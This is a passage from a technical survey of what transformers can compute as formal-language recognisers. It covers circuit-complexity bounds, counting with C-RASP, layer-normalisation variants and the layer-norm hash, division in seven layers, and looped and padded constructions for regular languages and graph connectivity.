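An average-hard model can recognise PARITY by counting the 1s and then looking up whether the count is odd. The start marker and every 1 have value 1, and all other symbols have value 0. Uniform attention at the end marker then produces p/n, where p is one more than the number of 1s and n is the number of positions. The lookup from the previous section, with keys (j, j²), finds position p. If the position encoding also contains (−1)ʲ, the model reads (−1)ᵖ there. For 10110, p is 4 and the model reads 1, so p is even, the number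 of 1s is odd, and the model accepts.

### The TC⁰ ceiling

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved that fixed-depth transformers with average-hard attention and floating-point numbers recognise only languages in TC⁰. Strobl tightened the result in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (2023) by showing that a machine with logarithmic memory can build the circuits. Both proofs limit the precision of the numbers, so they leave open whether exact arithmetic would let the model recognise more languages.

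Chiang (2024) proved in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* that it doesn't for average-hard attention, in models with rational weights and no layer normalisation. He stores each number as a fraction of two whole numbers. Averaging up to n fractions requires a common denominator, which can be n times as long as the original ones. If the position encodings have p bits, the numbers after L layers have at most a constant multiple of p · nᴸ bits, which is polynomial because L is fixed. TC⁰ circuits can add n numbers of polynomial length, and can multiply, divide and compare such numbers, so they can carry out the whole computation exactly.

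Softmax needs exponentials, which generally aren't rational. Chiang shows that TC⁰ circuits can still compute them to polynomially many bits, along with the square roots in layer normalisation. A softmax transformer with that precision, which is far more than the log n bits in most constructions, therefore also stays in TC⁰. So does one with exact real numbers, provided its output always stays at least 2^(−p(n)) away from the decision threshold for some polynomial p.

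Every regular language is either complete for NC¹ or in ACC⁰, which is AC⁰ with extra gates that count modulo a constant. Chiang points out that average-hard models with suitable position encodings recognise all the regular languages in ACC⁰. They can't recognise the NC¹-complete ones, such as W(S₅), unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. For languages in general, TC⁰ is only an upper bound at fixed depth, and the exact match with TC⁰ mentioned in the previous section requires padding symbols.

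### C-RASP as a lower bound

C-RASP is a small programming language for showing what causally masked softmax models can do. A program computes truth values and whole numbers at every position. As Altabaa and colleagues explain, it can move information between positions only by counting: at position i, it counts how many positions up to i satisfy a condition. It can then compare these counts. A compiler turns each count into a head with uniform attention, which produces the count divided by i. Since all counts at position i are divided by the same number, comparing the fractions gives the same result as comparing the counts. Layer normalisation can turn even a tiny difference between the fractions into a clear yes or no.

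Dyck(1) has a short C-RASP program. It counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks an error wherever there are more closing ones. It then counts the errors. On the string)(, it computes the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Error here | no | no | yes | no |
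| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The program accepts if the final counts of brackets are equal and there are no errors. Here the counts are equal but there is one error, so it rejects.

C-RASP covers only part of what softmax models can do. Its languages all lie in TC⁰, but some aren't in AC⁰, and some star-free languages have no C-RASP program. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a language depends only on the number of each symbol, not the order, C-RASP can recognise it only if finitely many linear inequalities between the counts define it. This excludes PARITY, because as a string of 1s gets longer, each inequality can change between true and false at most once, but PARITY changes with each added 1.

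Softmax models can also compare polynomials in the counts. For example, they can test whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. One layer computes the fraction of a's at every position. The next replaces that fraction with 0 wherever the symbol isn't an a, then averages over the string, which gives the square of the fraction. C-RASP can't express this test.

The other gap is retrieval, because where a head attends in C-RASP can't depend on what is at the current position. Altabaa and colleagues prove that some tasks therefore need much larger programs. One retrieval task needs programs of exponential size, even though a softmax transformer solves it efficiently.

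### Fixed precision takes counting away

Softmax models lose the ability to count if they store each number in a fixed number of bits. They also cannot recognise some languages that unique-hard attention can. Li and Cotterell (2025) show in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* that, with strict causal masks and no position encodings, these fixed-precision models recognise exactly the languages definable in a first-order logic with two variables, in which "there is" can refer only to earlier positions. For example, a formula can state that the string contains a c, with a b somewhere before it and an a somewhere before the b. Two variables are enough because the formula can reuse the variable for the c when it refers to the a.

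The limit comes from rounding. If a head spreads its weight over too many positions, each weight becomes so small that it rounds to 0. Only a bounded number of positions can have non-zero weights, so a head can't average over a long string. Even checking whether some earlier position satisfies a condition ψ is difficult, because the head returns 0 when too many positions satisfy it.

Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. Suppose a head can attend to only one position before its weights disappear:

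| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ is true here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head: ψ was true earlier | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ is true here and the first head returned 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head: the previous row had a 1 earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head returned 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails at positions 4 and 5, where two earlier positions satisfy ψ. The second head works because the third row can never contain more 1s than a head can handle. Together, the two heads give the right answer at every position.

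The finite automata that match this logic never return to a state once they have left it. An automaton for (ab)* must keep switching between two states, so these models can't recognise (ab)* or brackets with bounded nesting. Unique-hard attention can recognise both because its tie-breaking rule finds the most recent position that meets a condition. A fixed-precision softmax head can detect that such a position exists, but not which one is most recent. Average-hard attention has the same limits here because the penalties that would break its ties need precision that grows with the input.

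### Softmax in place of average-hard attention

All the results on hard attention are open to the objection that deployed models use softmax. The objection is serious for unique-hard attention, because a single softmax layer can recognise MAJORITY, which unique-hard attention cannot. Yang, Chiang and Angluin describe unique-hard attention as a stepping stone towards real transformers. They defend it by citing work from 2020 and 2021 in which trained attention heads often focused on very few positions.

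Average-hard attention is much closer to softmax, but how close depends on the length of the input. According to a lemma in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), if one of T positions has a score at least γ higher than all the others, the softmax weights differ from the hard ones by at most 2T · e^(−γ) in total. With γ = 10 and 1,000 positions, this bound is about 0.09. With a million positions it is about 91, which guarantees nothing, and getting back to 0.09 would take a γ of about 17. The lookup in the previous section is harder to approximate, because at position i the best score leads by only 1/i. At position 1,000 the lead is 0.001, so softmax with a temperature of 1 would barely favour the best position, and the temperature would have to drop to 0.0001 to turn that lead into one of 10.

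Lowering the temperature as the input gets longer solves this, and with log precision it gives the exact match that Svete and colleagues proved. The match can be exact because of rounding. If scores have b bits after the binary point, two different scores differ by at least 2^(−b), so a low enough temperature makes every weight round to 0 except those of the highest-scoring positions. A machine with logarithmic memory has to be able to compute this temperature from the input length.

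This result also holds for models with repeated layers and padding symbols, so it applies to the proofs for context-free languages. Those proofs use average-hard attention, but softmax models can recognise the same languages if the temperature is set for each input length.

It is not known whether one set of parameters can work for every length, though Svete and colleagues suspect that some dependence on length is necessary. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that softmax can simulate most kinds of hard attention using position encodings or other techniques, but Sälzer and colleagues still call the general question "a major open problem".

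Two special cases are settled. With fixed precision, Li and Cotterell's equality covers both kinds of attention. For languages that depend only on symbol counts, Sälzer and colleagues show that softmax attention can recognise every such language that average-hard attention can without masks or position encodings. Uniform attention is enough in that setting, and its weights are the same under both rules at any temperature. This argument doesn't cover models that look up a particular position, as the parsing constructions do.

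## Layer normalisation variants and what they make possible

Normalisation does no harm in the MAJORITY model because all its starting vectors have the same mean and the same length. Most constructions store numbers that differ between positions, so normalisation affects what information later layers can use. A small change to where normalisation applies lets a fixed-width model compute positions, compare integers and divide them, all of which the proofs for context-free languages need.

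### Layer norm and RMS norm

Layer normalisation, or layer norm, takes a vector x of D numbers, subtracts the mean x̄ from each and divides by the standard deviation:

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − x̄) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Here Var(x) is the average of (xⱼ − x̄)², ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMS norm, a simpler version, leaves out the mean and the shift:

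RMS(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + x_D²)/D + ε)

If the entries of x add up to zero and β is zero, both formulas give the same result.

Theorists usually simplify further by subtracting the mean and dividing by the length of what remains, so the result has length 1. The full formula gives length √D when γ is 1 and ε is 0, but D is fixed, so the next weight matrix can include the factor of √D. Dropping ε has larger consequences. Chiang notes in *Transformers* that the original definition sets ε to 0, but every implementation he knows of uses a positive value.

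### Where a layer normalises

Write f for a sublayer and h for the vector at one position. (For attention, f also depends on the vectors at other positions.) The variants differ in what they normalise:

- Post-norm, the 2017 design, normalises after the addition: h′ = LN(h + f(h)).
- Standard pre-norm normalises only the copy that the sublayer reads: h′ = h + f(LN(h)).
- Masked pre-norm first selects dimensions with a learned vector m: h′ = h + f(LN(m ⊙ h)).
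- Projected pre-norm allows any matrix M in place of the mask: h′ = h + f(LN(Mh)).
- Multi-pre-norm normalises k projections separately, joins the results and passes them to f.

"Masked" here means that the vector m hides some dimensions of a position's own vector. This is unrelated to the causal mask, which hides later positions.

Suppose h = (1, −1, 7, −7), which has mean 0 and length 10, and suppose for comparison that the sublayer's update is always (0, 0, −6, 6). With the simplified norm, the variants give the following:

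| Variant | What the sublayer reads | What the position stores afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | (1, −1, 7, −7) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Standard pre-norm | (0.1, −0.1, 0.7, −0.7) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Masked pre-norm, first two dimensions | (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Multi-pre-norm, two halves | (0.71, −0.71, 0.71, −0.71) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

With standard pre-norm, the next layer reads the first two entries as 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.1 and −0.1, although their stored values have not changed. They are scaled up because the other two entries made the whole vector shorter. Under standard pre-norm, every stored value affects the scale at which the others are read. The signs and ratios stay the same, but attention compares keys from different positions, and an unrelated slot can now make a key five times larger at one position than at another. Post-norm also changes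 the stored values themselves, so the original 1 is no longer available to later layers.

Masked pre-norm removes the interference, so the sublayer receives the first two entries as 0.71 and −0.71 whatever the last two contain. However, it would receive the same numbers if the first two entries were 5 and −5, so only the sign of the value is left.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal use the sign alone to test whether two numbers are exactly equal, which a feedforward sublayer can't do on its own. To compare x and y, the model writes x − y to an empty slot and reads back its sign σ, which is −1, 0 or 1. It then computes 1 − ReLU(σ) − ReLU(−σ), which is 1 if x = y and 0 otherwise.

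### Where multi-pre-norm comes from

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) defined projected pre-norm and multi-pre-norm in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, while proving that a transformer that writes out intermediate symbols before answering can simulate a Turing machine. In multi-pre-norm, a sublayer may "take k different projections of its input, apply layer-norm to each, and concatenate".

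Jerad and colleagues repeat this definition almost word for word in their appendix. Their main text describes a narrower version, in which the model normalises either the whole vector or separate subsets of its dimensions. The proofs rely on normalising disjoint subsets.

Merrill and Sabharwal added the condition on the norm later. The abstract of their 2023 workshop version gives the results without it. The full paper assumes projected pre-norm, and in its acknowledgements they thank David Chiang for spotting a mismatch between an earlier definition and standard pre-norm. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, they use the term "masked pre-norm" for a linear projection before the norm, which they had earlier called projected pre-norm.

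Multi-pre-norm is a convenience, because k + 1 layers with projected pre-norm can simulate one layer with k norms. Merrill and Sabharwal credit this argument to Chiang. Each of the first k layers normalises one projection and writes the result to empty slots. The last layer then normalises all k results as a single vector. Each result has length 1, so the vector has length √k and the norm divides it by √k. Multiplying the last layer's weights by √k undoes this. Since k is fixed, depth grows only by a constant factor.

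### The layer-norm hash

A norm preserves the direction of a vector and discards its length. To store a number z so that it survives, a model therefore needs a vector whose direction depends on z. The pair (z, 1) has this property, since the ratio of its entries is z. Adding the negatives gives (z, 1, −z, −1), whose entries add up to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing and RMS norm works equally well. The normalised vector is the layer-norm hash of z:

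φ(z) = (z, 1, −z, −1) / √(z² + 1)

Recent papers print the formula this way. The squares of the four entries in the numerator sum to 2z² + 2, so the vector has length √2, although Merrill and Sabharwal call it a unit vector. Their 2023 paper divides by √(2z² + 2), which gives length 1. The full layer-norm formula would give length 2. These constants don't affect a lookup, because they multiply all the scores equally.

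The hash is scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying z and 1 by the same positive number before normalising does not change it. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) derive simple arithmetic from this in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*. If the hash of z has first entries s₁ and s₂, swapping them, and likewise their negatives, gives the hash of 1/z. Replacing s₁ with as₁ + bs₂ (and −s₁ with −as₁ − bs₂) and normalising again gives the hash of az + b. For example, a model can get the hash of i − 1 from that of i by subtracting s₂ from s₁.

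### Positions and counts

Scale invariance also lets a model compute the hash of each position without a position encoding. As before, uniform attention with a causal mask and a start marker gives position i the number 1/i. The model then writes (1, 1/i, −1, −1/i) to an empty slot. This vector is (i, 1, −i, −1) divided by i, so normalising the slot gives the hash of i.

At position 4, for example, the attention head returns 1/4. Dividing the vector (1, 0.25, −1, −0.25) by its length, 1.458, gives (0.686, 0.171, −0.686, −0.171). Dividing (4, 1, −4, −1) by its length, 5.831, gives the same vector.

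Counts work in the same way. If c of the i visible symbols are 1s, one head returns c/i and another returns 1/i. Normalising (c/i, 1/i, −c/i, −1/i) gives the hash of c, which doesn't depend on i. Two positions with the same number of visible 1s therefore store the same hash, even if their averages differ. A padding symbol can obtain the hash of N by counting the symbols of the original string.

The previous sections used a different lookup, with keys (j, j²). As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, a model with layer norm can't represent unbounded numbers like j directly, but the entries of a hash stay bounded however large the integer is.

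### Why the best match is an equal integer

With the printed scaling, the product of two hashes is

φ(q) · φ(k) = 2(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

Expanding the brackets gives

(q² + 1)(k² + 1) − (qk + 1)² = (q − k)²

The right-hand side is never negative, so |qk + 1| is at most √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)), and the product is at most 2. The product equals 2 exactly when q = k. This holds for all real numbers, not only integers.

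Jerad and colleagues say the product is 1 exactly when q and k are equal. That is correct for hashes of length 1, but with the scaling in their paper, the maximum is 2. Their lookups still work, since attention depends only on which score is highest. The constant matters only when a construction compares the product with a fixed number or adds another term to it, and then the theorist has to adjust the weights.

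### How small the gap is

Half of the printed product is the cosine of the angle between the two hashes. For 3 and 4 it is 13/√170, or about 0.997, compared with 1 for an exact match. The gap gets much smaller for larger integers:

| n | 1 minus the cosine for n and n + 1 | 1/(2n⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0029 | 0.0062 |
| 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹³ |

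The formula in the last column follows from the identity above. The square of the cosine is 1 − 1/((n² + 1)((n + 1)² + 1)), which is close to 1 − 1/n⁴ for large n, so the cosine is close to 1 − 1/(2n⁴). The same estimate follows from geometry. The pair (n, 1) makes an angle of about 1/n with the horizontal axis, so the angle between the pairs for neighbouring integers is about 1/n², and the cosine of a small angle is less than 1 by about half the square of the angle.

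A model needs about 4 log₂ n + 1 bits after the binary point to represent a gap of 1/(2n⁴). The constructions therefore assume log precision, since any fixed number of bits fails beyond some length. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, the cosine for 64 and 65 already rounds to 1, so the model can't distinguish 64 from 65.

The hash also needs very sharp attention. Average-hard attention selects the highest score however small its lead, but softmax would need a temperature of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to turn the lead at n = 1,000 into a lead of 10. The hash has bounded entries, but it needs much sharper attention than the lookup with keys (j, j²), which had a lead of 0.001 at position 1,000.

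The small gap also makes it harder to break ties. A Turing machine can write to the same tape cell several times, so the model has to find the latest of several positions that store the same integer. It can add a small bonus that grows with the position, but the bonus mustn't exceed the gap, or a recent wrong answer could beat an older right one. Merrill and Sabharwal build the bonus from 1/i, where i is the position. The difference between 1/(i − 1) and 1/i is 1/(i(i − 1)), and taking differences twice more gives 6/(i(i − 1)(i − 2)(i − 3)). From position 5 on, a hundredth of this is below 1/(2i⁴). The model subtracts that hundredth from the score, which favours later positions because the amount subtracted shrinks as i grows.

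### Rewriting a slot

A repeated layer has to clear its slots between passes, because otherwise the layer adds each new hash to the old one. For example, if a slot holds the hash of 3 and the next pass adds the hash of 4, layer normalisation returns the hash of about 3.43, because that is the direction of the sum.

Because a stored hash is already normalised, a feedforward sublayer can replace it in one step by adding the new hash minus the old one.

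A newly computed number usually isn't in this form. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal need two layers to store it. The first layer computes z and writes (z, 1, −z, −1) to the slot. The second reads the slot through a mask, which gives the hash, and recomputes z from the original inputs. It then adds the hash to the slot and subtracts (z, 1, −z, −1), leaving only the hash. Any later feedforward sublayer can erase the hash.

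Jerad and colleagues rely on erasing to keep the width constant while the number of layers grows. If every pass needed new slots, a block that ran log N times would need a width proportional to log N. With erasing, the model needs only enough slots for a single pass, plus those that carry results to the next.

### Division in seven layers

The division lemma in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that seven layers with a causal mask and masked pre-norm can divide whole numbers. Given a and m at position i, where a is at most i, the layers can store the hashes of the quotient and the remainder when a is divided by m. The model first finds the quotient and remainder for every position, then uses these as a lookup table.

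The table shows the intermediate results for m = 3, numbering the start marker as position 0.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Same quotient one position back | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same quotient two positions back | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
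| Remainder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

1. Position i searches for a position j equal to i/m, using the hash of i/m as its query. If the hash it retrieves matches the query, i is a multiple of m and j is the quotient. At position 6, the search finds position 2. At position 7, no position equals 7/3, so the equality test fails.
2. Each position attends to the most recent multiple of m and copies its quotient. Positions 7 and 8 both copy the 2 from position 6.
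3. Each position computes the hashes of i − 1 and i − 2.
4. It looks up these two positions and records whether their quotients equal its own.
5. It attends to all positions with its own quotient, except the first of them, and averages a value that is 1 only at the second. At position 8, the head attends to positions 7 and 8, where the values are 1 and 0, and returns 1/2. Normalising (1, 1/2, −1, −1/2) gives the hash of 2, which is the remainder. At multiples of m, a separate head detects the case and the model writes the hash of 0.
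6. Each position looks up position a and copies the quotient and remainder stored there. The causal mask is the reason why a can't be greater than i.
7. The last layer erases the intermediate results.

To find the most recent multiple, the second layer gives each position j a score of 1 if it is a multiple and 0 otherwise, then adds the first entry of the hash of j, which grows with j. The main text of Merrill and Sabharwal's paper correctly has a plus sign before this entry, but the appendix has a minus sign, which would select the earliest multiple.

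The first layer needs the hash of i/m. The lemma assumes that i and m are available in unnormalised form, but the hash depends only on their ratio. If m is a count such as N, uniform attention gives m/i, and normalising (1, m/i, −1, −m/i) produces the hash.

With m = 2, the lemma lets a model recognise PARITY without position encodings. The model counts the 1s, divides by 2 and checks the remainder. The PARITY construction in the previous section had to read (−1)ʲ from a position encoding. In the context-free proofs, the model uses division to compute, from each padding symbol's position, which parsing claim to check there.

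### How far this is from practice

Merrill and Sabharwal call projected pre-norm "a slight generalization of standard pre-norm". Standard pre-norm is the case where M is the identity matrix, so transformers with projected pre-norm can recognise every language that those with standard pre-norm can. The paper's constructions depend on this generalisation, but its upper bounds hold with or without it.

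In *Transformers*, Chiang reviews several ways for a transformer with average-hard attention to read a Turing machine's tape, all of which modify the architecture. Some replace the dot product with another score, some add terms such as j² to the position encoding, and some normalise only selected components. The constructions in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026) still use multi-pre-norm.

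Standard pre-norm causes difficulties only when a model has to turn a fraction such as c/i into a hash, because this requires normalising one slot separately from the rest. If every slot always holds a hash or another fixed-length vector whose entries sum to zero, the whole vector also has a fixed length, so standard pre-norm harmlessly divides everything by the same constant at every position.

Li and colleagues note that two newer architectures, peri-norm and reordered norm, provide projected pre-norm without an extra projection. Both normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. If the output matrix writes (c/i, 1/i, −c/i, −1/i) to one slot and zeros elsewhere, the norm turns those values into a hash. Models with these designs are therefore closer to the theory than models with standard pre-norm.

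The constant ε is a less visible departure, and it affects all the variants. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁵, a common default, and the model normalises (c/i, 1/i, −c/i, −1/i). The result is about 0.004 per cent too short when c is 5,000 and i is 10,000, but about 0.0026 per cent too short when c is 5,001 and i is 8,000. This difference is much larger than the gap between the hashes of 5,000 and 5,001, which is about 10⁻¹⁵, so a query for 5,000 would select the key for 5,001. A positive ε also turns the exact sign test into a ramp. The proofs need ε to be 0, or small enough for the input length.

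None of these papers proves that a result fails under standard pre-norm. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their constructions require projected pre-norm, but another proof of the same result might not.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that its theorems hold for both post-norm and standard pre-norm. The modified construction uses only the numbers 1 and −1, in pairs that add up to zero. Every vector then has mean 0 and variance 1, so layer norm leaves it unchanged. But storing an integer up to N this way takes about log N dimensions, whereas a hash takes four. The method therefore doesn't show that standard pre-norm is enough for a model of fixed width, and that question remains open for the context-free constructions.

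## Growing the model with repeated layers and padding symbols

Transformers with a fixed number of layers stay within TC⁰ even with layer normalisation. To go beyond this limit, theorists let the computation grow with the input while the parameters stay the same. Looping the layers makes the computation longer, and padding symbols give it more positions to work on at once.

### Blocks, repetitions and blanks

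A looped transformer has three blocks of layers, A, B and C. It runs A once, then B a number of times that depends on the input length n, then C once. The regular-language model described below has no layers in A, eight in B and nine in C. If B runs ten times, the model is 89 layers deep but has parameters for only 17 layers.

A padded transformer receives blank symbols after its input. All the blanks have the same embedding, so they add no information, but each one has its own residual stream. The extra positions raise the limit on how many pairs a head can compare in each layer, from n² with n positions to about n²ᵏ with nᵏ padding symbols.

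AHATᵈₖ is the class of languages that transformers with average-hard attention can recognise with O((log n)ᵈ) layer repetitions and O(nᵏ) padding symbols. When d is 0, the depth is fixed, and when k is 0, the number of padding symbols doesn't grow with the input. MAJORITY is in AHAT⁰₀. The 2026 theorem puts every context-free language in AHAT¹₆.

### Regular languages in logarithmic depth

Merrill and Sabharwal build a looped transformer that composes an automaton's transition functions in pairs up a binary tree, as the circuits for regular languages do. It runs its repeated layers once for each level of the tree.

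For example, an automaton can track a ball under three cups. The symbol a moves the ball from cup 1 to cup 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 1. The symbol b swaps cups 1 and 2. The ball starts under cup 1, and the automaton accepts if it finishes there. Each function can be written as three digits that give the destinations of a ball under cups 1, 2 and 3, so a is 231 and b is 213. The order of the symbols matters, since a followed by b gives 132 but b followed by a gives 321.

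On the string abaabaab, the rounds produce the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | a | b | a | a | b | a | a | b |
| Start | 231 | 213 | 231 | 231 | 213 | 231 | 231 | 213 |
| After round 1 | | 132 | | 312 | | 321 | | 132 |
| After round 2 | | | | 321 | | | | 231 |
| After round 3 | | | | | | | | 132 |

The final function sends cup 1 to cup 1, so the model accepts. Three rounds are enough for eight symbols, and each further round doubles the input length the model can handle.

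There are only 27 functions from three states to three states, so a table listing the composition of every ordered pair has 27² = 729 rows. The table's size depends on the automaton and not on the string, so one feedforward sublayer can hold it.

Every position starts active, and after each round every second active position drops out. The harder part is getting each active position to fetch the function of the previous active one. The causal mask also lets a position attend to itself, so a search for the latest active position would return its own function. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore have each position first copy the record of its left neighbour. Each active position then searches for the latest position whose left neighbour is active. The model composes the two functions and overwrites the old one with the result.

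Each position counts the active positions up to and including itself, and an active position stays active if its count is even. The test for evenness uses the seven-layer division from the previous section, which is why block B needs eight layers.

If the length isn't a power of two, some stretches are left unpaired. In abaaba, positions 2, 4 and 6 are active after the first round. Position 6 is third in the count, so it drops out in the second round while it still holds 321, the function for the last two symbols. Whenever the last active position is about to drop out, the end marker composes that position's function in front of the one it already holds. Here it collects 321 for the last two symbols and later 321 for the first four. Composing the two gives 123, and the model accepts.

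After the third round, the end marker still has to collect the function at position 8, even for eight symbols. Block C does this with one more copy of the eight layers. Its ninth layer looks up whether the function maps the start state to an accepting state.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* used the same kind of tree in 2022. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, its construction needs different parameters for each input length, has no residual connections and relies on special position encodings. Their own construction uses one set of parameters for strings of every length.

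### How long an input a given depth allows

The theorem also applies to ordinary transformers, because repeating a block a fixed number of times gives a fixed stack of layers. If the layers may differ from each other, each level of the tree can have its own spacing built into the weights, and the model no longer needs the division. Merrill and Sabharwal show that

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are then enough, where n includes the end marker and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The looped version needs 8⌈log₂ N⌉ + 9 layers for a string of N symbols, without the end marker. The table shows the longest inputs that these formulas allow.

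| Depth | Layers may differ (with end marker) | Repeated block (without end marker) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 4 |
| 80 | 262,144 | 256 |

Merrill and Sabharwal chose these depths to match language models from 2024, such as OLMo 7B, which has 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80.

The introduction to the May 2025 version of their paper gives 107 and 440,000 instead of 64 and 262,144. Those numbers come from leaving out the rounding, since 4 log₂ 107 + 5 is just below 32. With the rounding, any input of 65 to 128 symbols needs 33 layers. The paper's simplified bound, 2^((d−9)/4) + 1 for depth d, underestimates the lengths at about 54 and 220,000.

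All these figures are enough for even the hardest regular languages. Many others need less, and PARITY needs only a fixed number of layers. The theorem also doesn't rule out a shallower construction for the hard ones. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, the depth that trained models needed also grew with the logarithm of the input length.

### One padding symbol for each intermediate claim

Regular languages need no padding, because a tree over n symbols has only n − 1 compositions and the input positions can store them all. Other problems have more intermediate results than input symbols. One is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a directed graph has a path from vertex s to vertex t.

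For a graph with v vertices, Merrill and Sabharwal's model receives a v × v table of edges, v³ padding symbols, and the numbers s and t. Position (i, j) of the table records whether the model has found a path from i to j. Each padding symbol stands for a triple (i, k, j) and records whether the model has found a path from i to j through k.

Block B has two layers. In the first layer, the symbol for (i, k, j) looks up positions (i, k) and (k, j) and stores 1 if both contain 1. In the second layer, position (i, j) averages over the symbols for all possible midpoints k and stores 1 if the average is above 0. Each repetition therefore doubles the length of the paths the model can find. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, the first repetition finds the paths from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5, and the second joins them at 3. A path that never revisits a vertex has fewer than v edges, so ⌈log₂ v⌉ repetitions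 are enough.

The model has 17 layers before the repeated layers and one after them. By this count, 32 layers can handle graphs with 128 vertices, and 80 layers can handle graphs with about 2.1 billion. But padding becomes impractical long before depth does. A graph with 128 vertices needs 2.1 million padding symbols, and one with 2.1 billion vertices would need about 10²⁸.

### Fixed depth and polynomial padding give exactly TC⁰

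Padding doesn't let a fixed-depth transformer recognise languages outside TC⁰. The padded input's length is polynomial in the original length, so the circuits from the earlier upper bound still have polynomial size and constant depth.

Conversely, with enough padding, a fixed-depth model can recognise every language in uniform TC⁰. The proof uses a 1990 theorem by Barrington, Immerman and Straubing, which describes these languages by formulas of first-order logic. The formulas may use the quantifiers "for every position", "there is a position" and "for more than half of all pairs of positions". A formula has a fixed number k of variables, each of which can refer to any of n positions, so there are nᵏ ways to assign positions to the variables. The model has one padding symbol for each assignment.

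For example, the formula "for more than half of the positions i, there is a later position j with the same symbol" has two variables, so on the string aabab the model uses 25 padding symbols, one for each pair (i, j). Each padding symbol computes its i and j by dividing its number by 5, then looks up the symbols at those two positions. The one for (3, 5) stores 1 because positions 3 and 5 both hold b and 5 is later than 3.

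The model then evaluates the quantifiers from the inside out. For "there is a position j", each padding symbol attends to the five with the same i. When i is 3, their values are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 1/5, which is above 0, so all five store "true". For "more than half of the positions i", each padding symbol attends to the five with the same j. The inner statement is true for i = 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 3/5, which is more than 1/2, and the model therefore accepts.

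A head selects these padding symbols by matching the layer-norm hashes of all variables except the quantified one. For a quantifier over pairs, the match leaves out two variables. Each quantifier takes a fixed number of layers, so the depth depends on the formula, not the input.

The exponent k also depends on the formula, and no fixed exponent is known to work for all of TC⁰. Svete and colleagues conjecture that models without padding can't recognise all of TC⁰ if each position stores only about log n bits. Circuits whose size is a fixed power of n can simulate such a model, but some languages in TC⁰ may need circuits whose size is a higher power of n. The conjecture assumes that allowing higher powers adds languages in TC⁰. Theorists have proved this for AC⁰ circuits without a uniformity requirement, but not yet for TC⁰.

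### Adding repetitions gives TCᵈ

For every d of at least 1, transformers that repeat block B (log n)ᵈ times, with polynomial padding and log precision, recognise exactly the languages in uniform TCᵈ. The upper bound holds because one pass through block B corresponds to a threshold circuit of constant depth, so stacking (log n)ᵈ copies gives a circuit of depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ.

The lower bound has three steps. Svete and colleagues credit the argument to Merrill and Sabharwal and adapt each step to constant precision.

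The first step is to show that if a kind of transformer can recognise a language complete for some class, and can compute the reductions to that language, it can recognise every language in the class. Computing a reduction means determining which symbol belongs at any given position in the translated string. With enough padding, the transformer can do this for all positions in parallel and store the translated string in its padding. It then runs the recogniser for the complete language on that string.

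The second step shows that padded models can compute the reductions. Directed graph connectivity is complete for NL under reductions that first-order formulas can describe. A padded model of fixed depth can evaluate these formulas, and one that repeats its layers log n times can solve connectivity. Padded models with log n repetitions can therefore recognise every language in NL and compute any reduction that needs only logarithmic memory.

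In the third step, the model receives a description of a threshold circuit of depth about (log n)ᵈ, along with the circuit's input bits, and evaluates the circuit. Each repetition of the layers evaluates the gates whose input values are already known. For example, to evaluate a majority gate, the model averages the gate's inputs and tests whether the result is more than 1/2. The number of repetitions is proportional to the circuit's depth plus log n, where the log n term covers preparing the description.

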